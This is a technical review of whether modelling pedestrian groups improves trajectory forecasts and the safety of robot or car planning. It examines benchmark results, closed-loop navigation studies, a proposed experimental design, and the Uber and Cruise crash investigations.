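Socialality, the 2026 predictor that gives each person their own grouping limits, has much lower errors, averaging 0.17/0.29 m on ETH-UCY and 6.28/10.12 pixels on Stanford Drone. But Resonance, a 2025 predictor by some of the same researchers, does just as well without explicit groups, at 0.17/0.28 m and 6.27/10.02 pixels.

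Zou and colleagues also report that Socialality's average error is about 41% lower than GP-Graph's. That figure comes from a comparison with two versions of GP-Graph that both have an error of 0.29 m. The SGCN version of GP-Graph has an error of 0.23 m, and Socialality's error is 26% lower than that. Socialality also uses a different network from GP-Graph, so neither percentage measures the benefit of better groups alone.

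A more direct test compares Socialality with a version that has no groups.

| Scene | Without groups | With groups | Change in ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 0.510/1.052 m | 0.233/0.369 m | −54% |
| Hotel | 0.117/0.163 m | 0.102/0.156 m | −13% |
| Univ | 0.304/0.575 m | 0.240/0.428 m | −21% |
| Zara1 | 0.188/0.302 m | 0.168/0.294 m | −11% |
| Zara2 | 0.147/0.231 m | 0.130/0.223 m | −12% |
| Stanford Drone | 6.462/10.379 px | 6.283/10.121 px | −3% |

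Modelling groups reduced the forecast error in every test, but about 70% of the average improvement on ETH-UCY came from the ETH scene. In the other four scenes the average error fell by 3 cm, and on Stanford Drone it fell by less than a fifth of a pixel.

Socialality's large error at ETH without groups probably has a cause other than not knowing who is walking together. MSN, an earlier predictor from which Socialality takes its path generator, doesn't form groups either, yet its error in that scene is only 0.27/0.41 m. The version of Socialality without groups also lacks the part that treats companions and strangers differently.

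### Random groups

In another experiment, Zou and colleagues kept that part of the network and changed only who counted as a group member. The averages below cover the five ETH-UCY scenes.

| Who counts as a group member | ADE at ETH | Average ADE | Average FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People chosen by Socialality | 0.233 m | 0.175 m | 0.294 m |
| A random 80% of neighbours | 0.237 m | 0.180 m | 0.301 m |
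| Nobody | 0.237 m | 0.188 m | 0.317 m |
| Everyone | 0.254 m | 0.217 m | 0.370 m |

Emptying the groups raised the average error at ETH by 4 mm, compared with 28 cm in the previous test. Across all five scenes, emptying the groups raised the error by 13 mm, and using random groups instead eliminated more than half of that increase.

Zou and colleagues suggest that random groups help because they include some real companions by chance. Another possible explanation is that a random group gives the network more detail about some of the people nearby, whether or not they are companions. The network processes the full path of every group member, but reduces everyone else to average distances, directions and speeds in three areas: ahead to the left, ahead to the right, and behind. The error is highest when everyone is a group member, which leaves the three areas empty.

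Socialality's own groups still had the lowest average error in every scene. Their error was on average 6 mm lower than that of random groups, but the scores were reported without margins of error.

Socialality forms its groups from short forecasts of people's motion. In a third experiment, Zou and colleagues swapped these forecasts between neighbours at Zara1. Almost everyone ended up in a different group, and the average error rose from 0.169 to 0.256 m. With no groups at all, the error in that scene is only 0.187 m, so most of the increase probably came from the swapped forecasts themselves, which the network also uses to make the final forecast.

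### Basketball players

Basketball players react to each other far more than pedestrians do, so groups should matter more in a game. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *MART*, used recordings of NBA players to compare a version of their predictor that modelled only pairs of players with one that also modelled groups. Modelling groups reduced the error over 4 s from 0.731/0.912 m to 0.727/0.903 m, a reduction of less than a centimetre on either measure.

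The grouping method mattered more. When Lee and colleagues used GP-Graph's grouping method in the same predictor, the error was 0.740/0.913 m, slightly worse than with no groups. They attribute this to GP-Graph allowing each player only one group. A defender may need to be in two, for example when marking an opponent while coordinating with a teammate.

When Zou and colleagues gave Socialality the players' actual teams instead of having it infer the groups, its error over 4 s fell from 1.212/1.641 m to 1.172/1.521 m, with final-position error down 7%. Reliable group information can therefore help when people are working together closely, but a self-driving car has no record of which people are together.

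### James and Bakolas's errors

James and Bakolas also compared the errors of the two grouping methods they had timed, using the same three scenes, each shorter than 2 s.

| Scene | ADE, their method | ADE, DBSCAN | FDE, their method | FDE, DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.24 | 0.63 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 2.24 | 3.14 | 6.95 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 6.04 | 0.03 | 23.75 |

Their method had the lower error each time but, as with the timings, they didn't test a version without groups.

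These errors also aren't comparable with benchmark scores. For a larger set of 100 scenes, James and Bakolas added up the errors of everyone in a scene instead of averaging them. They don't say whether they did the same for the three scenes in the table, and they don't give a unit. A pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s covers only 2.6 m in 2 s, so if the unit is metres, a final error of 23.75 would be extraordinary for one person. The figure is more likely to be a total for several people, the result of a very bad forecast, or both.

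More importantly, the software received recorded positions during the run, though less often than they appear in the original data. Suppose a pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s stops just after the forecast begins. A forecast in which they keep walking is wrong by 6.2 m after 4.8 s. If the software receives the true position every 0.8 s, the error never exceeds about 1 m. A correction near the end would also explain how the final error in the third scene could be 0.03 when the average error was 1.12.

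### The case against modelling neighbours

Sceptics argue that a pedestrian's own recent motion contains nearly all the useful information, so a predictor gains little from data about anyone else, whether or not they are in the same group.

In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) tested a model that repeats a person's last step. With a single forecast per person, its average error on ETH-UCY was 0.39/0.83 m. The two best neural predictors in the comparison had errors of 0.44/0.91 m and 0.45/0.94 m, although one was designed to model interactions.

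They then gave the model 20 attempts by rotating its forecast by a random angle each time, usually less than 25° to either side. This reduced the error to 0.28/0.56 m, lower than the 0.32/0.60 m of the neural predictor Social-GAN, although Social-GAN was more accurate in three of the five scenes. The random angles contain no information about the pedestrian, so the improvement from 0.39 to 0.28 m is a sign of how lenient best-of-20 scores are.

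Schöller and colleagues also found that giving the networks less of a pedestrian's past motion did not reduce accuracy, and that adding neighbours' past motion made the forecasts worse. They concluded that interactions do happen, but are too complex for the networks to predict and usually have little effect on people's paths.

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, examined what trained predictors actually use. They measured each input's contribution with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among the players who produced it. If $e(S)$ is the forecast error when the predictor has only the inputs in the set $S$, the contribution of input $i$ out of $n$ is

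$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\,\bigl(e(S) - e(S \cup \{i\})\bigr)$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs. This is the average reduction in error from adding the input, over every combination of the others.

Suppose the only inputs are a pedestrian's own path and one neighbour. The error is 3.0 m with neither, 0.5 m with only the path, 2.8 m with only the neighbour and 0.5 m with both. Adding the neighbour reduces the error by 0.2 m without the path and by 0 m with it, so the neighbour's contribution is the average, 0.1 m. The path's contribution, calculated the same way, is 2.4 m.

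Makansi and colleagues took the contribution of the most helpful neighbour in each scene, then averaged these contributions over the dataset. A score of zero means even the most helpful neighbour added nothing. They found that leading predictors, including Trajectron++ and PECNet, based their forecasts only on the person's own past. This was true on ETH-UCY, Stanford Drone and nuScenes, a large dataset recorded from cars.

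PECNet is one of the predictors that GP-Graph improved. If PECNet was not using information about neighbours, groups may have given it social information that it had failed to learn. The improvement could equally have come from running the network three times.

### How strong the criticism is now

Constant velocity no longer has the best standard score. Socialality and Resonance both have average errors of 0.17 m, well below the 0.28 m of the constant-velocity version with random angles. But that doesn't show that the improvement comes from modelling neighbours, let alone groups.

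Supporters of interaction models can answer that the benchmarks contain too few interactions. Makansi and colleagues found that the predictors did use other people's motion on basketball data, so the networks can do so. Zou and colleagues also found, in their earlier work on GPCC, that surrounding people contributed most to the forecast on basketball data.

A small average improvement can come from a large improvement for a few people. Suppose modelling groups reduces the error by 50 cm for the 5% of pedestrians whose companions are about to stop or turn, and changes nothing for the other 95%. The average error then falls by only 2.5 cm, which is close to the gain from modelling groups in Socialality's four scenes other than ETH. Those 5% could be the pedestrians whose motion a car most needs to predict. But none of these tests reports separate errors for moments when a group stops, turns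 or splits, so the benefit at those moments is unknown.

Grouping didn't help more in a denser crowd. Bae and colleagues also tested GP-Graph on recordings from New York's Grand Central Station, where about 80 people are in view on average. Grouping reduced the final error there by 5 to 34%, depending on the predictor, compared with 16 to 40% on ETH-UCY, and the reduction was smaller for all four predictors. But people hurrying through a station may be more likely to walk alone, so a denser crowd doesn't necessarily contain more groups.

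Another reply is that ADE and FDE don't measure the main advantage of modelling groups, which is that companions' forecasts stay consistent. GP-Graph can use the same random numbers for everyone in a group, so that two friends slow down or turn together in each possible future. SGCN's error was 0.23/0.39 m with or without this sharing, because both scores are calculated from each person's closest path separately.

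Collision rates, which measure how often the forecast paths of different people collide, provide some evidence for this reply. Adding GP-Graph lowered the rate on ETH-UCY from 2.8% to 1.9% for SGCN and from 1.6% to 1.3% for STAR, although STAR's average error didn't change. Modelling groups therefore made the forecasts more consistent with each other, but a low collision rate doesn't show that a predictor correctly forecasts whether friends will cross together.

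The datasets are small, which weakens the evidence on both sides. Schöller and colleagues found that networks learn which way people usually walk in the training scenes. In the Hotel scene, most people walk up or down the image, whereas in the other scenes most walk across it. A basic recurrent network had an average error of 2.91 m on Hotel, compared with 0.27 m for a constant-velocity model. With only five scenes, one mismatch like this can change the overall result, even if it has nothing to do with social behaviour.

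### Cars and cyclists

None of these studies of explicit groups reports forecast errors on recordings made from a car. James and Bakolas ran their method on Argoverse 2 but show only example paths and groups. On Stanford Drone, the group studies combine all road users in one score, so readers can't tell whether grouping improves forecasts for cyclists.

Zou and colleagues expect modelling groups to help less in scenes with mostly vehicles, which is plausible because cars in a queue may have different destinations. There are no results for cyclists riding together.

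Grouping is also easier in the pedestrian datasets than it would be from a car. A car may lose sight of one of two friends just as they reach the kerb, when a camera on a roof or a drone would usually still see both.

A better test could use existing recordings. The inD dataset, which Finet and colleagues list, has 10 hours of overhead video of four German intersections, with 2,900 pedestrians. Researchers could run the same predictor on this data with real groups, random groups and no groups, and score its forecasts for the moments when people are deciding whether to cross. They could then repeat the test with the incomplete tracks a car would have.

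## Testing whether group forecasts make a vehicle safer

Forecast errors alone don't show whether a vehicle is safe, because safety also depends on how the planner responds to the forecasts. Measuring safety requires a closed-loop test. The two studies that ran one with the group shapes described earlier used a robot among pedestrians, not a car on a road.

### Replayed and reacting road users

In a closed-loop simulation, the other road users can either replay their recorded paths or react. Replayed pedestrians stay on those paths even if a robot is now in the way. Reacting pedestrians choose each step using a rule or a trained model, so they can slow down or step aside.

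Replay keeps the real human motion but produces false collisions once the self-driving vehicle departs from the recording. *AETHER* (2026) compares the two methods for four driving planners. In replayed traffic, 39 to 47% of runs ended in a collision, mostly because the planner's car left its recorded path and a recorded vehicle ran into the back of it. When the other vehicles could react, collisions that weren't the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9 in 656 runs. Collisions that were its fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference that could be due to chance.

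Simulated reactions may be wrong too, even when the model reproduces undisturbed traffic well. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that the simulated drivers whose motion came closest to the recordings were not always the best at avoiding a car that did something new.

Many researchers compare planners for cars using nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded city driving. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduces nuPlan, vehicles in the simulator can react, but pedestrians and cyclists can't, because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. A family that would have waited for the car therefore walks into the road as recorded, and a researcher can't use nuPlan to find out whether the children would have followed the adults if the car had slowed down.

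Robot researchers often simulate pedestrians with ORCA, a geometric rule similar to GAMMA's in which everyone does part of the avoiding. ORCA has no force that keeps companions together, and its simulated pedestrians give way very readily. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) cites an experiment in which an agent that didn't try to avoid anyone was safer in an ORCA crowd than an agent that followed the rule, because the crowd got out of its way. Real pedestrians probably fall between replay, in which nobody makes room, and ORCA, in which nearly everyone does.

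### The G-MPC study

In their 2021 study of G-MPC, Wang and colleagues used both kinds of pedestrian. In each of the five ETH-UCY scenes, the robot had to move with the main flow of people in one task and cross it in another. They cut the recordings into 732 trials, each with at least five pedestrians in the area the robot had to pass through. The robot's top speed was 1.75 m/s, a brisk walking pace.

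The researchers compared G-MPC with versions of the same planner that treat pedestrians individually and use their current positions, constant-velocity forecasts or Social-GAN forecasts. They tested four hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Without forecasts, group outlines keep the robot farther from people than individual positions do, with longer paths and similar success | Held in every scene |
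| With forecasts, the same is true | Partly held: distances were larger in most scenes, but the robot succeeded less often when crossing replayed crowds |
| Simulated lidar works about as well as exact positions | Held for distance, but paths were longer in the densest scene, where success also fell among reacting pedestrians |
| The robot enters groups' space less often | Partly held: a general trend, not always statistically significant |

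Most of the failures when crossing replayed crowds were timeouts, the freezing robot problem described earlier.

The fourth hypothesis favours G-MPC by design, because a group's "space" here is the outline that G-MPC's planner tries to avoid, and the individual planners have no information about it. Still, in at least one example with reacting pedestrians, the robot using individual forecasts cut through a group and made one member stop, while G-MPC's robot went round behind the group.

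### The visible-edge study

In 2026, Wang and Steinfeld ran their visible-edge method on the same ten tasks. The table gives averages for tests in which pedestrians reacted and the robot had everyone's exact position. The planner in the last row also treats pedestrians as individuals and was trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error in simulation.

| What the planner used | Success | Minimum distance from people | Path length |
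|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no forecast | 100% | 1.30 m | 18.5 m |
| Individuals at constant velocity | 99.9% | 1.46 m | 18.1 m |
| Individuals forecast by Social-GAN | 99.2% | 1.42 m | 18.2 m |
| Group outlines, no forecast | 99.3% | 1.67 m | 23.6 m |
| Group outlines at constant velocity | 99.8% | 1.81 m | 23.3 m |
| Group outlines around Social-GAN forecasts | 99.3% | 1.82 m | 23.1 m |
| G-MPC | 99.8% | 1.80 m | 23.2 m |
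| Visible edges | 99.8% | 1.75 m | 22.8 m |
| Reinforcement learning | 100% | 0.92 m | 14.0 m |

With group forecasts based on visible edges, the robot stayed 33 cm farther from people than with individual Social-GAN forecasts, but its path was 4.5 m longer. Wang and Steinfeld describe the larger distance as safer, but every method succeeded in at least 99% of runs, so there were almost no collisions for grouping to prevent. The reinforcement-learning planner came closest to people and never failed. The extra distance may make a robot less intrusive, but these results don't show that it reduces collisions.

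The success rate also counts hitting a person as the same failure as timing out after waiting too long, although only the collision is dangerous.

With visible edges, the success rate fell from 97.1% with exact positions to 92.8% when the researchers combined simulated lidar with replayed pedestrians. Wang and Steinfeld attribute the failures to people on fixed paths being unable to avoid the robot. But people couldn't avoid the robot when it used G-MPC either, and G-MPC succeeded in 97.5% of the same tests. The robot may have moved towards people behind the front row, whom the pentagon leaves out.

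The trial with a real robot and six people compared visible edges with the reinforcement-learning planner, so it can't show whether groups work better than individual forecasts. When the robot's path crossed theirs, participants rated the visible-edge robot as more natural and comfortable. It tended to pass behind them, while the reinforcement-learning robot often cut in front. When the robot moved with the flow, they preferred the reinforcement-learning planner, although it drove between the oncoming pairs. The visible-edge robot swung wide to avoid everyone, and participants found it hard to tell where it was going. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the ratings suggest that keeping farther away can make a robot harder to predict.

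### Forecast or margin?

Switching from individuals to forecast groups both changed the robot's forecast and gave it larger shapes to avoid. The table above makes it possible to roughly separate the effects of these two changes.

When the robot uses no forecast, switching from individuals to group outlines raises its minimum distance from people by 37 cm. Predicting that those outlines move at constant velocity adds another 14 cm, so the outlines themselves account for nearly three quarters of the total gain. A robot that avoids the groups' current outlines also stays farther from people than one that uses any of the individual forecasts.

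As with replayed pedestrians, the choice of group forecast hardly matters. Constant velocity, Social-GAN and G-MPC's neural network give distances within 2 cm of each other. Wang and Steinfeld also formally tested whether visible edges are equivalent to G-MPC, treating a difference of up to 20 cm in minimum distance as negligible. By that standard, even G-MPC with no forecast would be close to equivalent, since removing the forecast reduces the distance by only 12 cm.

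Larger shapes have this effect because the planner's cost for being near people is $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the distance in metres to the edge of the shape. Suppose the robot is about to pass 1.5 m to the side of someone walking at 1.3 m/s. If the planner treats the person as a point, the cost is $e^{-1.5} = 0.22$. G-MPC's personal space extends 1.1 m to the side, so its edge is 0.4 m from the robot and the cost is $e^{-0.4} = 0.67$. This is about three times as high, whether or not the person has a companion.

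Neither study includes a control planner that forecasts individuals but gives each of them a margin as large as the one groups get. The lidar tests happen to contain something close to it, an individual version that treats every laser point as an obstacle. The simulator drew each pedestrian as a circle with a radius of 0.5 m, so the nearest laser point was about half a metre closer to the robot than the person's centre, which works like a wider margin without any grouping. The next table compares this version with two group methods, all among reacting pedestrians. Each row's baseline is the individual version with constant velocity and exact positions.

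| Change | Extra distance from people | Extra path | Distance gained per extra metre of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual laser points at constant velocity | 20 cm | 3.3 m | 6.3 cm |
| Visible edges, exact positions | 29 cm | 4.6 m | 6.2 cm |
| Group outlines at constant velocity, exact positions | 35 cm | 5.1 m | 6.7 cm |

All three gain distance with about the same trade-off, as one would expect if grouping only made the robot more cautious. The comparison is rough, because the lidar tests also add measurement noise and hide some people from the robot.

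People walking together usually stay so close that wide individual margins would cover nearly the same ground as a group outline. For two people 0.8 m apart, each with a circular margin of 1.1 m, the circles cover 5.52 m² and the smallest convex shape around them covers 5.56 m². At 2 m apart, the circles cover 7.5 m² and the convex shape 8.2 m². Group outlines therefore help mainly when a group is spread out and the robot might otherwise drive through the middle.

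Margins around individuals can also help without groups. In *SAGE*, Hu, Liwang and colleagues (2026) give each person or vehicle a margin that depends on its type. These margins push the robot's planned path away as the software generates it. They report fewer collisions and fewer intrusions into personal space on pedestrian recordings and synthetic scenes. They didn't compare these margins with group outlines, so that control is still missing.

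### Whether lower forecast error improves driving

Even if a group forecast adds little, a more accurate one might add more, provided that planners benefit from accuracy. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) connected eight predictors to a simulated car driving among pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. They used a simple planner and a more sophisticated one that allows for uncertainty. The car drove 50 scenarios with each predictor, and they combined its safety, speed and smoothness into one score. Because collisions were rare, they measured safety by how often the car came within 1 m of someone.

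If lower forecast error always went with better driving, the correlation between the two would be close to −1. When Tran and colleagues measured error on a fixed dataset, their figures imply a correlation of about zero for the simple planner and about +0.65 for the sophisticated one, meaning that higher error went with better driving. When they measured error during the drive itself, the correlations were about −0.77 and −0.51. The results differ because the car acts on its forecasts and other road users respond to the car. They will behave differently around a car whose predictor makes it hesitate than around one whose predictor makes it push ahead, and a recording doesn't show how they would respond to either. Tran and colleagues call this the "dynamics gap" and calculate that it explains 70 to 77% of the mismatch.

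Computing time also affected the scores. When the simulation ran in real time, constant velocity scored 0.75, better than all the neural predictors, and the slowest predictor, which needed about a quarter of a second, scored 0.53. With thirty times as long to compute, constant velocity scored 0.76 and the slowest predictor scored 0.68. G-MPC needed more than half a second per planning step, so a car would have lost some of the benefit of its forecasts before it could act on them.

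Experiments with real robots gave similar results, with one exception. Poddar and colleagues had a self-balancing robot cross a space of 3.6 by 4.5 m at about 0.8 m/s, with one or three people. When people cooperated, Social-GAN's average error was 0.26 m, compared with 0.39 m for constant velocity. Part of this advantage may be an artefact, because 0.26 m appears to be the error of the best of 20 forecasts. A single Social-GAN forecast was less accurate than constant velocity in two of the three types of encounter. Neither the robot's distance from people nor its travel time differed significantly between the methods, but with 10 or 20 runs per method, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

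In a later, larger study, *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 people build block towers in pairs while a robot drove among them at up to 0.3 m/s. The robot used five methods in turn, ranging from ignoring people to planning its path together with theirs. Lower forecast error was associated with lower productivity for the people and for the team as a whole, and had no significant relationship with how uncomfortable people said they felt.

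Stratton and colleagues think this is because forecasts with the same average error can be wrong in very different ways. If a robot underestimates someone's speed, it may try to pass in front of them without enough time and end up blocking their way. Similarly, a forecast that puts a pedestrian half a metre too far along a crossing has the same error as one that puts them half a metre short, still on the kerb, but only the second would lead a car's planner to treat the lane as clear.

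People also cooperated less than the robot did. The researchers measured how much each side changed course to avoid a collision. In Michigan, where the robot weighed 25 kg, people on average moved slightly towards the collision and left the robot to avoid it. In Toulouse, where the robot weighed 227 kg, they changed course slightly to avoid it. Size may explain the difference, though the two groups of participants differed in other ways.

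The exception is a study of a delivery robot. *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (Aslam, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) compared a small neural predictor with constant velocity. With one pedestrian, the neural predictor kept the robot 0.50 m away instead of 0.31 m and got it to its goal four seconds sooner. With two or three pedestrians, it still kept the robot farther away, but the robot took longer to reach its goal. Each predictor had only ten runs. The constant-velocity prediction error with one pedestrian was also 1.66 m, far higher than usual on pedestrian recordings, so the baseline may have been unusually weak.

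Car planners show a similar pattern. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) tests one planner on nuPlan, where the top score is 100. The planner scored 41.1 without forecasts and 92.8 with simple forecasts that assumed constant velocity. Perfect knowledge of what everyone would do raised the score only to 93.8.

Many driving scenes are easy, which could hide the value of a good forecast. *Closing the Loop* therefore uses 50 scenes from nuPlan in which the car and another road user would have reached the same spot at nearly the same time. The other road users followed their recorded paths, and the car averaged 8 to 10 m/s. One planner planned for only the most likely future, while the other prepared a separate plan for each of several futures and delayed choosing between them.

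| Forecast | Collisions, one future | Score, one future | Collisions, several futures | Score, several futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 12% | 0.75 | 2% | 0.88 |
| MTR | 12% | 0.70 | 8% | 0.82 |
| MTR with 86% fewer parameters | 16% | 0.70 | 2% | 0.85 |
| Simple physical models | 18% | 0.70 | 4% | 0.75 |

Even with perfect forecasts, the first planner crashed in 6 of the 50 scenes and the second in 1. Changing the planner improved safety more than changing the predictor did. Better forecasts improved the second planner's overall score, up to a point. But each collision in 50 scenes counts for 2 percentage points, so the differences between predictors reflect outcomes in just a few scenes.

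Forecasts that jumped from one moment to the next also seemed to hurt the first planner, which kept having to revise its plan. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between the steadiness of forecasts and driving performance. If steadiness does matter, grouping carries a risk, because a group's forecast can jump whenever somebody joins or leaves the group.

There is some evidence for forecasting companions together. In *SICNav-Diffusion* (2025), the robot navigated best with a predictor that forecast everyone's motion jointly, although that predictor wasn't consistently the most accurate. A planner may benefit more from compatible forecasts than from a few centimetres of extra accuracy, and group information could help make companions' forecasts compatible without merging the companions into one outline.

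### From a slow robot to a car

The simulated robots could change speed and direction instantly. At 1.75 m/s, one moves 17.5 cm in the 0.1 s between decisions, and then it can stop or go sideways. A car at 10 m/s needs 12.5 m to stop, so it has to decide earlier, when the forecast is less certain, and a late correction may not help.

The robots may also have planned only 0.8 s ahead. Their plans covered eight steps, and the printed formula implies that each step lasted 0.1 s. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 8 m in 0.8 s, which is less than its stopping distance. The finding that the choice of group predictor hardly matters may not hold over 4 s, when a group has time to decide to cross.

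With group shapes, the robot stayed safe mainly by taking a path about 5 m longer to keep its distance, but a car in a lane can't do this. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m on either side, so it can't stay 1.75 m away from someone standing at the edge. It has to slow down instead, so a larger region adds travel time. For example, a car that brakes gently from 10 to 5 m/s for a group on the pavement, passes them over 20 m and speeds up again loses about three seconds. A minimum distance in metres is also a poor measure for a car, since passing someone at 0.85 m is normal at walking pace but frightening at 50 km/h.

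Needless braking is also a risk, because the driver behind may not expect it. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) gives the example of a pedestrian walking along the pavement. If a predictor outputs many candidate paths and one unlikely path enters the road, the car may react to a crossing that never happens. A group outline wide enough to reach into the lane would have the same effect.

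Right of way changes what counts as a failure. A robot that waits too long in a crowd fails by timing out, but a car is often right to wait at a marked crossing. Pedestrians also know these rules and may step out in front of a car at a crossing when they would hold back elsewhere.

An error with a car also has far greater consequences. A 1,500 kg car moving at 10 m/s has about 75,000 J of kinetic energy, while the heavier of Stratton and colleagues' robots had about 10 J at its top speed.

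Closed-loop tests at car speeds exist, but they don't include groups. Cheng and colleagues report that allowing for uncertainty about each driver's intent made their simulated self-driving cars safer without slowing traffic, but the simulation included no pedestrians.

### A test that would settle the question for cars

A convincing test would keep the car, the planner and the basic predictor the same and change only how the software handles groups. Wang's experiment with paired forecasts is a good template because it removed one component and left every individual forecast unchanged. The test for groups needs at least six versions.

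| Version | Forecast | Region to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Individuals | Each person separately | Normal margin |
| 2. Individuals with wide margins | Each person separately | Margin enlarged until the car loses as much time as in version 4 |
| 3. Groups without a forecast | None | Current group outline |
| 4. Groups with a forecast | Several futures for each group, including splits | Group outline in each future |
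| 5. Linked individuals | Companions' decisions linked | Normal margin |
| 6. Random groups | As in version 4 | Outline around randomly chosen neighbours |

The comparison between versions 2 and 4 is the most important. If both have the same number of collisions for the same delay, grouping helps only by widening the margin, which a designer can do without finding any groups. Version 5 tests whether it is enough to link companions' decisions while still forecasting each person individually. The researchers should also try several margins for every version, so that no result depends on one setting.

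The test could use the crossing without traffic lights described earlier, with its twelve pedestrians. Some runs should use the Milan mix of mostly single people and pairs, and others the larger groups of a shopping street. In some runs, a group crosses together. In others, one member follows 0.7 s late, half the group stays behind, or friends stand talking at the kerb and never cross. The test should also include strangers waiting side by side, to check whether the car mistakes them for a group.

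Much of the software for this test already exists. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) connects Autoware to CARLA, a driving simulator, and fixes the road layout, the car's speed and the point at which the pedestrian starts to act so that runs are comparable. Its tests include no other road users. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes simulated pedestrians with human limits on what they perceive and how quickly they decide and move. These pedestrians reproduce ten known features of how people cross, and collide with cars less often than CARLA's standard pedestrians. Researchers would need to add ties between companions, for example by letting them decide as one with probability $c$, and repeat the test for several values of $c$.

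The simulator must keep running while the software computes, or slow grouping methods will look better than they are. The car should also detect and track people with simulated sensors, because one of the cases where group information could help most is when one member of a group blocks the car's view of another.

The results should report each kind of failure separately. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) avoids a combined driving score for this reason and reports collision rates at every half second up to 6 s. A test of group forecasts would mainly report collisions that are the car's fault, speed at impact, hard braking, time lost, and stops for people who never meant to cross. Scores of this kind may eventually replace some closed-loop tests. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) finds that measures of whether a car's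 plan avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress ranked eight driving systems in nearly the same order as closed-loop tests did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. However, eight systems are too few to rely on, and these measures score the car's plan rather than its forecasts of other people.

The test would also have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose the car hits someone in 2% of these deliberately difficult runs with individual forecasts and in 1% with group forecasts. In 50 runs of each version, the expected difference would be only half a collision. Researchers would need about 2,300 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

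Simulated pedestrians could still react in ways that real ones don't. The researchers could check the simulation against overhead recordings of real groups at crossings, comparing how often companions split up and how long followers wait. They could then repeat the most informative scenes on a test track, using moving dummies, to see whether the car brakes as it did in the simulator.

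## What crashes, recalls and driving records show

The closed-loop tests of group forecasts used slow robots, but self-driving cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads with their own predictors. After a few crashes, investigators or the companies published what the car had predicted. Three of these cases involve things that moved together: a woman and the bicycle she was pushing, the two halves of a bus, and a pickup truck and the vehicle towing it.

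### The pedestrian whose class kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any marked crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the software's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car first detected her 5.6 s before impact, while travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph).

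| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between these two paths |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's way |
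| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its way |

Two rules in the predictor explain most of these paths. It gave each object a goal based on its class, and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the class changed. Without those positions, the software had no record of her walking across the road, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

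Even the correct class might not have been enough to predict the pedestrian's path, because the predictor gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could forecast that they would cross the road only by using their measured velocity, and only while their class stayed the same.

At 1.5 s before impact, the car planned to steer around the pedestrian, but by 1.2 s it no longer could. Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second because the company was worried about false alarms, and it relied on the person in the driver's seat to react. The car started to slow down 0.2 s before impact and hit her at about 17 m/s.

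A correct forecast would have had to come early for the car to stop in time. Without treating the situation as an emergency, the software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase the braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop from 20 m/s. Based on its recorded speeds, it was about 50 m from the point of impact 2.6 s before the crash, but only 28 m away at 1.5 s.

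Uber later changed the predictor to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to include crossing outside a marked crossing among a pedestrian's possible goals. In Uber's simulation of the crash with newer software, the car began braking more than 4 s before the original impact and didn't hit the woman. But the new software also recognised her as a pedestrian from 88 m away, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of better prediction.

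The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator looking at her phone instead of the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

The same fault could have affected grouping. Graph-SIM, for example, groups each class of road user separately, so it would have put a friend walking beside the woman in a different group from her while the software classed her as a vehicle or bicycle.

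### The bus with a hidden front half

On 23 March 2023, a self-driving car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of a San Francisco bus that had two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop in front of it. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one, and the bus slowed down.

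Cruise explains that the software had recognised the bus as two connected sections and predicted that the rear would follow the front. Because it predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving, it predicted the same for the rear, although the rear was visibly slowing down. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 4.5 m/s (10 mph). The recall covered 300 vehicles, and Cruise had updated all of them within two days of the crash, according to NHTSA (2023).

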